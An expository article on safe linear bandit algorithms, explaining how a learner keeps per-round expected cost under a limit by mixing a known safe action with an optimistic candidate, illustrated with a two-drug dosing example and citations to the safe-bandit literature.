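# Safe exploration in bandits by interpolating between a known safe action and an optimistic candidate

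## The bandit problem with an unknown safety limit

A bandit problem is a model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a learner (in practice, an algorithm) chooses one action and receives a noisy reward for it, but doesn't see the rewards the other actions would have given. The aim is to maximize total reward over many rounds. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payout rates a gambler can discover only by playing. In the safe version, each action also has a cost, and the expected cost must stay within a fixed limit in every round, including the early rounds, when the learner knows almost nothing about costs.

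One family of algorithms explores safely by interpolating between two actions. The learner starts with a known safe action, picks a second that looks promising but may be unsafe, and plays a mixture of the two, with enough weight on the safe action to keep the mixture within the limit. To guarantee this, the learner needs estimates of reward and cost, and a bound on their errors.

### A treatment mix with a toxicity limit

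Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, motivate the problem with a trial that treats patients with cocktails of d drugs. An action is a vector x of d numbers, one dose per drug. Its expected benefit is θ·x, the sum of the doses weighted by an unknown reward vector θ. Its expected harm, for instance the drop in a liver-function score, is a·x for an unknown cost vector a. Medical experts set the limit b, the largest drop they consider safe. After treating patient t with the mix x_t, the learner observes two noisy numbers:

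y_t = θ·x_t + noise (the benefit), and z_t = a·x_t + noise (the harm).

The noise reflects differences between patients. The learner knows b and the set X of available mixes, and it must satisfy a·x_t ≤ b in every round t. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses this form of the model, which goes back to *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019). In an earlier version, from *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), the reward and the constraint depend on the same unknown vector, and the learner gets no separate measurement of the constraint.

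Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two drugs with θ = (0.8, 0.6), a = (0.8, 0.2) and b = 0.4, and that the available mixes are all non-negative dose vectors of length at most 1. Per unit dose, the first drug is a third more effective than the second and four times as toxic.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so an individual patient's reaction can still exceed b, as Zhang, Wu and Lin note in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026). In *Safety by Design* (2026), Dragazis and Pacchiano consider this too weak for dosing, because a larger dose can make the response less predictable as well as stronger. They require the realised cost of each round to stay under the limit with high probability, which adds a noise allowance that increases with the dose. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues loosen the rule by having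 the learner draw its action from a probability distribution and applying the limit only to the average cost over that distribution.

All of these are round-wise constraints, and they differ from the cumulative budgets of "bandits with knapsacks", where each action uses up part of a shared resource and only the total matters. Under a budget, as Gangrade and Saligrama explain in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025), a learner can "bank" safety in cautious rounds and "spend" it on dangerous ones. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, illustrate this with two options, one with reward 1/2 and risk 0, the other with reward 1 and risk 1. If the tolerated average risk is 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, the best plan under a budget takes the risky option 100 times, each time at ten times the tolerated level. That may be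 fine for money or bandwidth. In a trial it would mean alternating placebos with harmful doses, and the patients who receive the harmful doses gain nothing from the placebos of the others. (Constraints that compare the learner's running reward with that of a baseline are cumulative too.)

### Regret, and why ordinary optimism breaks the limit

Write x\* for the action with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a·x ≤ b. The regret after T rounds is the total expected reward lost against playing x\* throughout:

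R_T = Σ θ·(x\* − x_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A learner does well if R_T grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round then shrinks to zero. In the two-drug example, x\* is about (0.26, 0.97), mostly the milder drug, with reward 0.79 and cost exactly 0.4. Without the limit, the best mix would be (0.8, 0.6), with reward 1 and cost 0.76. Each round spent on that unsafe mix lowers the regret by 0.21, so a small regret is not evidence of safety, and the limit must be a separate requirement.

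The usual way to get low regret is optimism in the face of uncertainty. For every action, the learner computes an upper confidence bound, which is the estimated reward plus the amount by which that estimate may be too low. It then plays the action with the highest bound. Either the action is as good as its bound suggests, or the estimate was uncertain and the new observation corrects it.

This recipe does not take cost into account. In the first round of the two-drug trial, every mix of full length 1 ties for the highest bound, and about five in six of them (measured by angle) break the limit. As the reward estimates sharpen, the learner drifts toward (0.8, 0.6), whose cost is nearly twice the limit, and stays there. Ruling out any mix whose *estimated* cost exceeds b is not enough, because the standard estimate of a starts at zero, so every mix passes the test at first. Later, the learner's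 optimism still leads it to favour mixes it has rarely tried, and the cost estimates for those tend to be poor as well. The learner therefore has to know how far off each cost estimate can be.

### Estimates and confidence widths

The learner estimates both vectors by regularised least squares. It collects its past actions in a d × d matrix,

V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, summed over the rounds s before t,

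where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps V_t invertible before there is enough data. The estimates are

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s and â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s z_s.

How far â_t·x can be from a·x depends on how well the past actions cover the direction of x. We measure this coverage by the length ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x), which is smaller when coverage is better. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has given the first drug alone, at full dose, 99 times. Then V_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A full dose of the first drug now has length 1/10, while a full dose of the second still has length 1, as it did before the trial began.

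The confidence width of an action is this length times a factor β_t. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, supplied the bound on which the later safe algorithms rely. In the form that Hutchinson and colleagues use, it assumes that actions have length at most 1, that θ and a have length at most a known S, and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

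|θ̂_t·x − θ·x| ≤ β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} and |â_t·x − a·x| ≤ β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, for all x and all t at once,

where β_t = ρ√(d log((1 + (t−1)/λ)/(δ/2))) + √λ·S.

The first term of β_t accounts for the noise and grows very slowly with t, and the second accounts for the bias toward zero that λ introduces. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues write β_t for the square of this quantity. The true cost vector lies in a confidence ellipsoid around â_t, the set of all vectors v with ‖v − â_t‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions that the learner has tried more often.

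The words "for all t at once" are important in a safety guarantee because a bound that held with probability 99% in each round separately would be of little use over 1,000 rounds. If the failures were independent, at least one would be almost certain. When the bound holds for all t at once, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that no estimate for any action is off by more than its width at any point in the run. In the remaining runs there is no guarantee, and the learner may break the limit without noticing.

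The proof bounds the accumulated noise, weighted by the past actions. For any fixed direction, a suitable exponential of this weighted noise is a non-negative process whose expected value never exceeds 1. Averaging over normally distributed directions preserves this property. By Markov's inequality, the averaged process exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, even at a random time that depends on the data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues take this time to be the first round in which the confidence bound fails. The probability that the bound ever fails is therefore at most δ, without dividing δ among the rounds. The argument also holds when the learner picks each action based on earlier results, which ordinary least-squares theory for independent data does not cover.

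### How quickly the widths shrink

Each time the learner plays an action, V_t grows in that direction and the width there falls. The elliptical potential lemma limits how much width a learner can meet in total. For λ = 1 and actions of length at most 1, Gangrade and Saligrama state it as

Σ ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/d)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The lengths of the played actions, each measured when the action is played, sum to order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. With two drugs, the average length is at most 0.40 over 100 rounds and at most 0.06 over 10,000.

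To prove the bound, let w_t denote ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant of V_t by 1 + w_t², so the sum of log(1 + w_t²) equals the logarithm of the determinant's total growth. After T rounds, the d eigenvalues of the matrix sum to at most d + T, so this logarithm is at most d log(1 + T/d). Since w_t is at most 1, w_t² is at most 2 log(1 + w_t²), and the squares therefore sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/d). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound on the sum of the w_t. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) points to a matching lower bound of order √(T log T) in one dimension, so the dependence on T cannot be improved.

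For a bandit without a safety limit, the regret bound follows almost directly from the lemma. The optimistic value of the chosen action is at least the true value of the best action, and it exceeds the chosen action's true value by at most two widths, 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Summing over rounds bounds the regret by 2β_T times the sum in the lemma. Since β_T is of order √d, this bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible, because Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound of order (d−1)√T that holds even when the constraints never bind.

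The lemma applies only to the actions that the learner plays. An action that the learner repeatedly considers but never plays, or plays only in altered form, can stay as uncertain as it was at the start. The regret proof for ordinary optimism therefore does not carry over directly to a safe algorithm that rejects its optimistic choice and plays something else.

### Pessimistic and optimistic sets

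With a confidence width for every action, the learner can sort the actions by what it knows of their cost. The pessimistic set contains those that pass even if the estimate errs in the dangerous direction:

P_t = {x in X : â_t·x + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b}.

The optimistic set contains those that would pass if the estimate errs in the harmless direction:

O_t = {x in X : â_t·x − β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b}.

When the confidence bounds hold, the true safe set contains P_t and is contained in O_t. If x is in P_t, its true cost is at most its estimated cost plus the width, which is at most b, so x is safe. If x is safe, its estimated cost minus the width is at most its true cost, which is at most b, so x is in O_t. Moradipari and colleagues note that the largest cost of x over all vectors in the confidence ellipsoid is exactly â_t·x + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}. An action is in P_t if it would be safe under every cost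 vector in the ellipsoid, and in O_t if it would be safe under at least one.

Suppose a single drug has a dose x between 0 and 1, a true cost of 0.8x and a cost limit of 0.4, so doses up to 0.5 are safe. If the estimated cost is 0.9x ± 0.3x, the pessimistic set ends at a dose of 1/3 and the optimistic set at 2/3.

A learner that stays inside P_t never breaks the limit as long as the confidence bounds hold. But x\* tends to lie right at the limit, as in the two-drug example, so it can remain outside P_t for a long time. A learner that plays freely from O_t can always choose x\* but will sometimes break the limit. The doubly-optimistic algorithm of Chen and colleagues allows such violations by design, and its total violation grows like √T, up to logarithms. It therefore meets the standard of soft enforcement but not of hard enforcement, which requires that, with high probability, no round breaks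 the limit.

### Why the first round needs prior knowledge

The learner has no data before the first round, so its first action cannot depend on the cost vector a. If a is unrestricted, any non-zero action x could be unsafe, because a could be a multiple of x large enough to make a·x twice the limit. Choosing at random among non-zero actions does not help, because for some cost vectors about half of the draws or more would break the limit. The zero action is safe because it has zero cost in a linear model, but playing it gives no information about a, since the measurements are pure noise and V_t does not grow. The learner therefore needs some prior knowledge to be safe from the first round and still make progress.

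A bound on the length of the cost vector a is enough to identify some safe actions. If a has length at most S, then every available action x of length at most b/S is safe, because a·x is at most S times the length of x. Amani and colleagues' algorithm begins by playing random actions from such a set. Dragazis and Pacchiano similarly use the zero dose and known bounds on the patients' features and the cost vector to find an initial interval of safe doses. In the two-drug example with S = 1, the ball of radius 0.4 is safe from the start. The best mix in it has reward 0.4, about half the reward of x\*.

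The other common assumption is a known safe action x0 whose cost lies strictly below the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues call an assumption of this kind necessary to guarantee safety, and Gangrade and Saligrama write that hard enforcement is achievable only with such an action. Its safety margin, Γ = b − a·x0, gives the learner room to begin exploring. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) says that work with zero violation generally relies on a margin of known size. The learner of Zhang and colleagues is given x0 and b but not Γ, and computes a lower bound on Γ from the cost measurements. In the drug trial, x0 can be giving no treatment, which has zero cost, so the margin equals the limit, 0.4.

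## Why part of the line from a safe action to a candidate is safe

The safety margin at x0 lets the learner take a step toward an action that may be unsafe. For a candidate x̃ and a weight γ between 0 and 1, it plays

x(γ) = γx̃ + (1−γ)x0.

The action (1 − γ)x0 + γx̃ is x0 at γ = 0, x̃ at γ = 1, and a point on the straight line between them when γ is between 0 and 1. In the drug trial, where x0 is no treatment, γ = 0.5 halves every dose in the candidate mix.

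Showing that part of the line beyond the safe action x0 is safe requires convexity, slack at x0 (a·x0 < b), and a bound on how fast a·x rises along the line. The safe set, which consists of the available actions with a·x ≤ b, is convex whenever X is, so every point between two safe actions is safe. But the candidate x̃ may be unsafe (if the learner knew it to be safe, it could play it). With only one safe end, convexity implies that the safe part of the line is a single unbroken piece starting at x0, and that piece could be x0 alone. For example, if a·x0 = b and a·x̃ > b, every point on the line after x0 is unsafe.

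### The weight when the costs are known

Write c0 = a·x0 and c1 = a·x̃. Because the cost is linear,

a·x(γ) = (1−γ)c0 + γc1,

so it changes at a constant rate from c0 to c1. If c1 is at most b, the candidate is safe and γ can be 1. Otherwise the cost reaches the limit at

γ = (b − c0)/(c1 − c0),

and every smaller weight is safe too. The numerator is the safety margin Γ, and the denominator is the total rise in cost along the line. With a limit of 0.5, a safe action that costs 0.2 and a candidate that costs 0.9, the learner can go 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 of the way.

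Rearranging the equation gives (1−γ)(b − c0) = γ(c1 − b), which Zhang and colleagues call a lever rule. The slack at the safe action times its weight equals the excess at the candidate times its weight. In the example, 4/7 of 0.3 equals 3/7 of 0.4.

In the two-drug trial, the mix with the highest reward was (0.8, 0.6), but its cost of 0.76 exceeds the limit of 0.4. Shrinking it toward no treatment gives γ = 0.4/0.76, or about 0.53. The resulting mix, (0.42, 0.32), is safe, but its reward is only 0.53, well below the 0.79 of the best safe mix x\*. The interpolation guarantees safety but not a good reward, which depends on choosing a good candidate.

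### Pessimistic costs in place of true ones

The learner doesn't know c1 and may not know c0 either. Putting estimates into the formula is not safe. Suppose the candidate's estimated cost is 0.7 when its true cost is 0.9. The formula gives γ = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the true cost of the mixture is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, which is over the limit of 0.5.

Upper bounds do work. If c̄0 is at least c0 and c̄1 is at least c1, the true cost of the mixture is at most (1−γ)c̄0 + γc̄1, and so the weight

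γ = (b − c̄0)/(c̄1 − c̄0)

is safe, provided that c̄0 < b < c̄1. For the candidate, c̄1 is its pessimistic cost. For the safe action, the learner can use any valid upper bound, including one that it had before the trial began.

With the same limit of 0.5 and a safe action with a known cost of 0.2, a candidate with a pessimistic cost of 0.9 gets a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. If the learner knows only that the safe action costs at most 0.25, the weight falls to 0.25/0.65, or about 0.385. Uncertainty about x0 reduces the visible margin and also raises the bound on the safe action's part of the mixture. If new data lower the candidate's pessimistic cost to 0.6 and the safe cost is known to be 0.2, the weight rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The candidate's true cost need not have changed. The learner can move further toward the candidate because it has ruled out the worst possibilities.

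### Testing the mixture itself

The formula bounds the cost of each end separately. The learner can do better by computing the pessimistic cost of the mixture directly. Write p_t(x) = â_t·x + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} for the pessimistic cost of an action, as in the definition of the pessimistic set P_t. The first term is linear, so it splits exactly between the two ends. The second is a norm, which obeys the triangle inequality:

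‖γx̃ + (1−γ)x0‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ γ‖x̃‖_{V_t⁻¹} + (1−γ)‖x0‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

Adding the two terms gives

p_t(x(γ)) ≤ γp_t(x̃) + (1−γ)p_t(x0),

which means that p_t is convex. Plotted against γ, the pessimistic cost of the mixture lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the ends. When the confidence bounds hold, the true cost lies below both. If p_t(x0) < b < p_t(x̃), the straight line reaches b at the weight given by the formula, with c̄0 = p_t(x0) and c̄1 = p_t(x̃). The curve can't reach b any earlier. The largest weight at which the mixture passes the test p_t(x(γ)) ≤ b is therefore at least as large as the formula's weight.

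The pessimistic cost of an action x uses the worst cost vector in the confidence ellipsoid. Pacchiano and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that this vector is â_t + β_tV_t⁻¹x/‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which depends on the direction of x. Bounding the two ends of the line separately allows a different worst vector for each, but there is only one true cost vector, and a single vector usually can't be the worst for both. Bounding the ends separately therefore usually gives a looser bound on the cost of a point between them than bounding that point directly.

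The difference can be noticeable. Suppose the safe action has an estimated cost of 0.1 with a width of 0.1, and the candidate an estimated cost of 0.5 with a width of 0.4. Their pessimistic costs are 0.2 and 0.9, as before, and the formula gives 0.43. Suppose also that V_t is diagonal and that x0 and x̃ lie along different axes, so that their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. The mixture's pessimistic cost is then

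0.1 + 0.4γ + √((0.4γ)² + (0.1(1−γ))²),

and it reaches 0.5 at γ = 0.49.

### When the formula is exact

The two weights agree when the pessimistic cost is linear along the segment, for instance when x0 is the zero action. In that case, each point on the segment has the form γx̃, and its width is γ times the width of x̃.

The same result holds for a non-zero safe action x0 if the learner knows its cost c0 exactly and uses that cost in its estimates. Pacchiano and colleagues split every action into a part along x0 and a part perpendicular to it. Since c0 is known, so is the cost of the first part. They subtract that cost from each measurement and estimate only the cost of the perpendicular part, which has d−1 dimensions. The safe action has no perpendicular part, so its cost has no uncertainty, and the perpendicular part of the mixture is γ times that of x̃. The pessimistic cost of the mixture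 is therefore (1−γ)c0 + γc̄1, and the largest γ that keeps it within b is (b − c0)/(c̄1 − c0). They use this mixture in a regret proof, and the learner never has to play it.

*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) describes a simpler route, which is to move the origin. Subtracting x0 from every action and x0's known cost from every limit turns the safe action into the zero action. The only side effect is that the bound on the actions' length may double.

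When the learner can't blend its options, as with K different treatments, it has to choose between them by lottery, and the limit applies to the lottery's average cost. Pacchiano and colleagues consider two options whose costs have upper bounds u1 < b < u2, and find that the best lottery that uses both plays the second with probability (b − u1)/(u2 − u1). This is the same formula, and it is exact even if the first option's cost is uncertain, because their algorithm bounds each option's cost separately and averages the bounds, without using a norm.

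### Several constraints

Suppose there are m constraints, with cost vectors a_1, …, a_m and limits b_1, …, b_m. Each constraint has its own largest allowed weight, which is 1 if the candidate already passes it, and the learner uses the smallest of these weights as γ. Say the trial also limits the rise in blood pressure to 0.3, and the safe action has a cost of 0.1 and the candidate a pessimistic cost of 0.5. The largest weight for this constraint is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The liver constraint allows only 3/7, so γ is 3/7. Once new data raise the liver weight to 0.75, blood pressure becomes the binding constraint, and γ stops at 0.5. The safe action needs slack in every constraint, because a single constraint without slack can force γ to 0. The safety margin Γ is therefore defined as the smallest gap between the safe action's cost and the limit across all constraints.

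The extra constraints add little uncertainty. The matrix V_t depends only on the actions played, so the same matrix works for every constraint. To make all the confidence bounds hold simultaneously, Gangrade and Saligrama only have to replace 1/δ with (m+1)/δ inside a logarithm.

Taking the largest weight that satisfies every constraint also works outside bandits. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, apply this rule to a noisy linear system whose state and input must each stay within limits with a set probability. The noise is normally distributed, so they can write these limits as linear constraints on a covariance matrix, which takes the place of the action. They first compute an optimistic covariance matrix, then move it toward the one the system would have if the controller did nothing. Their pessimistic term is linear in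 the covariance matrix, so the formula is exact here too, even though they must estimate the do-nothing covariance from data.

### Finding the weight

Because p_t is convex, the weights that pass the test form a single closed interval, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a one-dimensional search can find its upper end. The learner first tests the candidate itself and plays it if it passes. If it fails and x0 passes, the learner tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the segment whose lower end passes and whose upper end fails, and repeats. In the example with the exact weight of 0.49, the first midpoint (0.5) fails and the next five (0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.469 and 0.484) pass. Twenty tests locate the weight to within one millionth. The learner plays the lower end of the last interval, which has passed the test, so stopping the search early gives up a little reward but is still safe. With one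 constraint, the learner can skip the search and solve a quadratic equation for the weight, because the squared width of x(γ) is a quadratic function of γ.

The safe action x0 can itself fail the test. In the first round, the estimated cost of every action is zero, but the width at a non-zero x0 may already exceed b. The estimates come only from the data and don't include the prior knowledge that x0 is safe. In such cases, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues plays x0 anyway, which narrows the width there.

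The same search would not work for the optimistic set. Subtracting the width there makes the test function concave along the segment, so the weights that pass can form two separate intervals. In higher dimensions, this makes it hard to maximise anything over the optimistic set. Finding a good candidate can therefore take much more computation than shrinking it, which Gangrade and Saligrama call "trivial".

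### Safety does not depend on the candidate

The learner plays only x0 or actions that pass the test, and every action that passes is safe when the confidence bounds hold. The only requirement on x̃ is that the segment from x0 to x̃ lies in X, so the candidate can come from an optimistic calculation, a random draw or a guess.

This argument requires the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues to hold for all actions at once. Suppose the learner compares thousands of mixes and proposes the one with the lowest estimated cost. That mix's estimate is more likely than most to be low because of noise. A bound that held with high probability for each fixed mix separately would not cover a mix chosen this way.

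The 2024 algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues takes its candidates from an off-the-shelf online optimisation method and scales them down until they pass the safety check. An adversary picks a new loss function in each round, which the learner sees only after acting, while the unknown linear constraints stay fixed. A constant in the regret bound depends on which optimisation method is used, but the safety guarantee is the same for all of them. A bad source of candidates can waste rounds, for example by always proposing a useless drug, but it can't make the algorithm exceed the safety limit.

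The segment can also start from a different point, as long as that point passes the test. The algorithm in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (2024) starts from the point it played last and moves toward an optimistic point while staying in the pessimistic set.

### Moving along the segment or projecting

Projection, a more familiar way to repair an unsafe choice, replaces it with the nearest point that passes the test. It is just as safe as interpolation, since the played action also lies in P_t. The two methods differ in computation, reward and the information the learner gains.

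*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with a "ray mask", which pulls actions toward the centre of a known safe set. When the set is given, projection requires solving a quadratic program, while the ray mask requires only a linear program. The ray mask works on any star-shaped set, meaning one that contains the whole segment from its centre to each of its points. Finding an unknown centre can take a lot of computation, but a bandit learner can use its known safe action x0. The linear ray mask pulls even actions that were already safe toward the centre, whereas the weight rule leaves a candidate unchanged if it passes the test.

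Projection may well give a higher reward than shrinking in a single round. In the two-drug trial, if we treat the true limit as the boundary of the pessimistic set for simplicity, the safe mix nearest to (0.8, 0.6) is about (0.38, 0.49). Its reward is 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the shrunken mix. Projection mainly reduces the toxic first drug, while shrinking reduces both drugs in proportion.

Hutchinson and colleagues nevertheless chose scaling over projection in their 2024 algorithm, because a scaled action keeps the candidate's direction and so gives more information about the constraints in that direction. In the two-drug trial, suppose V_t starts as the identity matrix, so that the candidate (0.8, 0.6) has length 1 in the norm that determines its width. After 100 rounds, this length falls to 0.19 with the shrunken mix and 0.31 with the projected mix. More rounds of the projected mix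 can never bring it below 0.27, because that mix points about 16 degrees away from the candidate. A learner that kept proposing this candidate and playing the same projection would therefore always remain unsure about it. In practice the candidate changes as the estimates do, so the example doesn't prove that projection fails.

With x0 = 0, moving along the segment rules out such lasting uncertainty, because the candidate's width is always the width of the played action divided by γ. As long as γ is not too small, a candidate can't stay uncertain while the learner keeps playing its shrunken version. If x0 is not zero, the played action also contains a share of x0, and the triangle inequality gives a slightly weaker relation:

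γ‖x̃‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ ‖x(γ)‖_{V_t⁻¹} + (1−γ)‖x0‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The learner must then also keep the width at x0 small, which it can do by playing x0 often enough.

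## What must hold of the safe action, the action set and the constraint

### The safe action needs slack

If the cost of x0 is exactly b, the numerator of the weight formula is zero. Any candidate whose pessimistic cost exceeds b then gets a weight of 0, and the learner plays x0 instead. Playing x0 measures only the cost of x0, so the candidate can get a weight of 0 again in the next round, and learning may never start.

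A change to the drug trial shows that a cleverer rule would not help. Suppose every patient must receive one unit of drug in total, so giving no treatment is not an option and the learner chooses only the share s of the first drug. With a = (0.8, 0.2), the cost is 0.2 + 0.6s, and the limit of 0.4 allows shares up to 1/3. If the standard mix has a share of exactly 1/3, changing the share in one direction breaks the limit and changing it in the other lowers the cost. The learner doesn't know which direction is safe and can't find out by giving the standard mix again. If it must not break the limit, it has to stay at 1/3 forever, even when a smaller share would work better.

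The learner can start exploring if x0 has some slack Γ. When the cost vector has length at most S, every available action within Γ/S of x0 is safe, just as every available action within b/S of no treatment is. Suppose the standard mix has a share of 0.2 and so a cost of 0.32, which leaves a margin of 0.08. With S = 1, the learner can safely try shares between about 0.14 and 0.26 and learn from those measurements whether the cost rises or falls with s.

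Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, impose the same condition in a model where the constraint is on the reward, whose expected value must stay above a threshold in every round. Their safe action is a baseline arm, and they note that the learner can explore near it only if the threshold is strictly below the baseline's reward. Any positive margin satisfies these conditions, but the regret bounds grow as the margin shrinks.

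The safe action must also remain available. In many applications the set of actions changes from round toround, for example because each patient has different allergies. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) therefore assumes that the safe action x0 belongs to the action set in every round. The paper suggests thinking of x0 as a company's current strategy, which is safe and performs reasonably well.

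### Known cost, or only known to be safe

A company that has used a strategy for years may know its cost c0 almost exactly. Then x0 always passes the safety test, the weight formula is exact, and the margin Γ = b − c0 is known. If the learner has only an expert's judgement that a treatment is safe, the safety guarantee still holds, because the learner can play x0 even when x0 fails the test, but Γ is unknown.

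The size of the margin matters because some algorithms use it as a setting. The 2020 algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, for instance, widens its reward bounds by a factor that depends on 1/Γ, and its regret proof needs that factor to be large enough. If c0 is unknown, the algorithm first plays x0 repeatedly. Let ĉ(n) be the average of the first n cost measurements, and let

w(n) = √(2 log(1/δ)/n)

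be the confidence width of that average, for noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The learner stops at the first n for which

ĉ(n) + 3w(n) ≤ b.

Suppose that every average is within w(n) of c0. Then the test can pass only if the margin Γ is at least 2w(n), which takes at least 8 log(1/δ)/Γ² rounds. The test is certain to pass once 4w(n) has fallen to Γ, which happens by round 32 log(1/δ)/Γ². The stopping time therefore lies between these two numbers, which are about 3,700 and 14,700 for Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

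If the learner stops after n rounds, it estimates Γ as √(8 log(1/δ)/n), which lies between Γ/2 and Γ. It then keeps the data from these rounds and starts the main algorithm, now estimating the whole cost vector, including the part along x0.

The wait is longer in practice than in this example, because the bound has to hold at every possible stopping time. Pacchiano and colleagues set δ = 1/T², which keeps the total chance of failure below 2/T. For a trial of a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, the wait is then between 22,100 and 88,400 rounds. For a trial of 10,000 rounds, even the minimum wait is 14,700 rounds, so the trial would end before the test was complete. The wait is proportional to the noise variance, so reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 would make all these numbers 100 times smaller.

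S-COLTS, an algorithm by Gangrade and Saligrama that draws its candidates at random, begins in a similar way. It plays x0 and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the gap between the cost and the limit, separately for each constraint. It stops once every lower bound is at least half the corresponding upper bound. The smallest lower bound, Γ0, then lies between Γ/2 and Γ. With one constraint, this rule is the same as the previous one: both stop when the average observed gap reaches three widths. The difference is in the widths. S-COLTS uses

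√(4 log(m(1 + log n)/δ)/n)

for m constraints, which is valid for all n at once and doesn't depend on T. For one constraint, Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the learner stops after roughly 11,100 to 45,200 rounds, however long the trial is.

x0 can fail the safety test even when its margin is well estimated. The average of repeated measurements has a confidence width that doesn't depend on the number of drugs, but the confidence ellipsoid has to cover errors in all d directions and can be much wider at x0. S-COLTS therefore has a second rule, which is to play x0 again whenever the width at x0 exceeds Γ0/3. This width is the usual one times a factor that allows for the random draws. After n plays of x0, ‖x0‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at most 1/√n, so the number of these rounds is at most of order 1/Γ², times the square of the factor in front of the norm. That factor grows slowly with t, so the learner occasionally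 has to return to x0 later in the run. The rule ensures that x0 satisfies the randomly drawn constraints with slack, so the set of possible candidates is never empty.

### The learner must be able to play the segment

The learner must be able to play the point between x0 and x̃ that the safety test certifies. It can if the action set is convex, because a convex set contains the segment between any two of its points. Moradipari and colleagues assume a convex action set, and the drug trial has one because its doses can be adjusted freely.

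Interpolation needs less than convexity. It is enough that the action set is star-shaped around x0 (the bandit papers say "star-convex"), so that for every x in X and every γ between 0 and 1,

γx + (1−γ)x0 is in X.

Suppose the drugs in the trial interact badly, so each patient can receive any dose of a single drug but never two drugs together. The midpoint between a dose of one drug and a dose of another is a forbidden combination, so the action set isn't convex. But the segment from no treatment to any permitted dose contains only smaller doses of the same drug, so the learner can still interpolate.

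Hutchinson and colleagues call a set like this, made of finitely many rays from the origin, a finite star-convex set. Besides making learning possible, this structure can make it easier. In a linear model, knowing the constraint value and reward of one dose to within some error fixes those of every other dose of the same drug to within a proportional error, so the learner only has to compare the k directions, one for each ray. Their Safe Phased Elimination algorithm works in phases that double in length. During each phase, it plays the action with the largest confidence width. At the end, it discards directions with low estimated reward and extends the remaining ones as far as the safety test allows. Its regret is of order √(dT)/b², up to logarithmic factors, compared with d√T/b for their algorithm for general star-convex sets. The improvement requires k to be much smaller than 2^d, and when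 b is small, the extra factor of 1/b can cancel it. In a simulation with ten directions, the general algorithm had lower regret.

If the learner has a finite list of treatments that it can't dilute or blend, it can interpolate only by lottery, and each patient still receives one treatment or the other. Suppose the two treatments have costs of 0.2 and 0.9 and the limit is 0.5. The lottery can then pick the second treatment with probability up to 3/7, at which point three patients in seven, on average, receive a treatment that costs almost twice the limit. Lotteries are therefore useful only if the limit applies to the expected cost of the draw. If every treatment given must be safe, the learner can leave x0 only for treatments that it can certify from other data, for instance through a linear model of shared ingredients. It has no such data when the treatments have nothing in common.

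Some continuous action sets also have gaps. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car approaching an intersection as another car is coming. It can go slowly and let the other car pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it, but a collision-avoidance module blocks every action in between. If slow driving is the safe action and hard acceleration is the candidate, interpolating between them gives a moderate acceleration, which the module blocks.

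For such problems they replace star-convexity with a "local point assumption", which allows the action set to have any shape that meets two conditions. First, it must contain all points within some small distance ε of x0. (In their setting all actions lie in a common hyperplane, so this applies only to points in that hyperplane.) Second, if an action's cost is between b − ι and b, for some small ι, the set must also contain the part of the segment from that action toward x0 along which the cost stays above b − ι.

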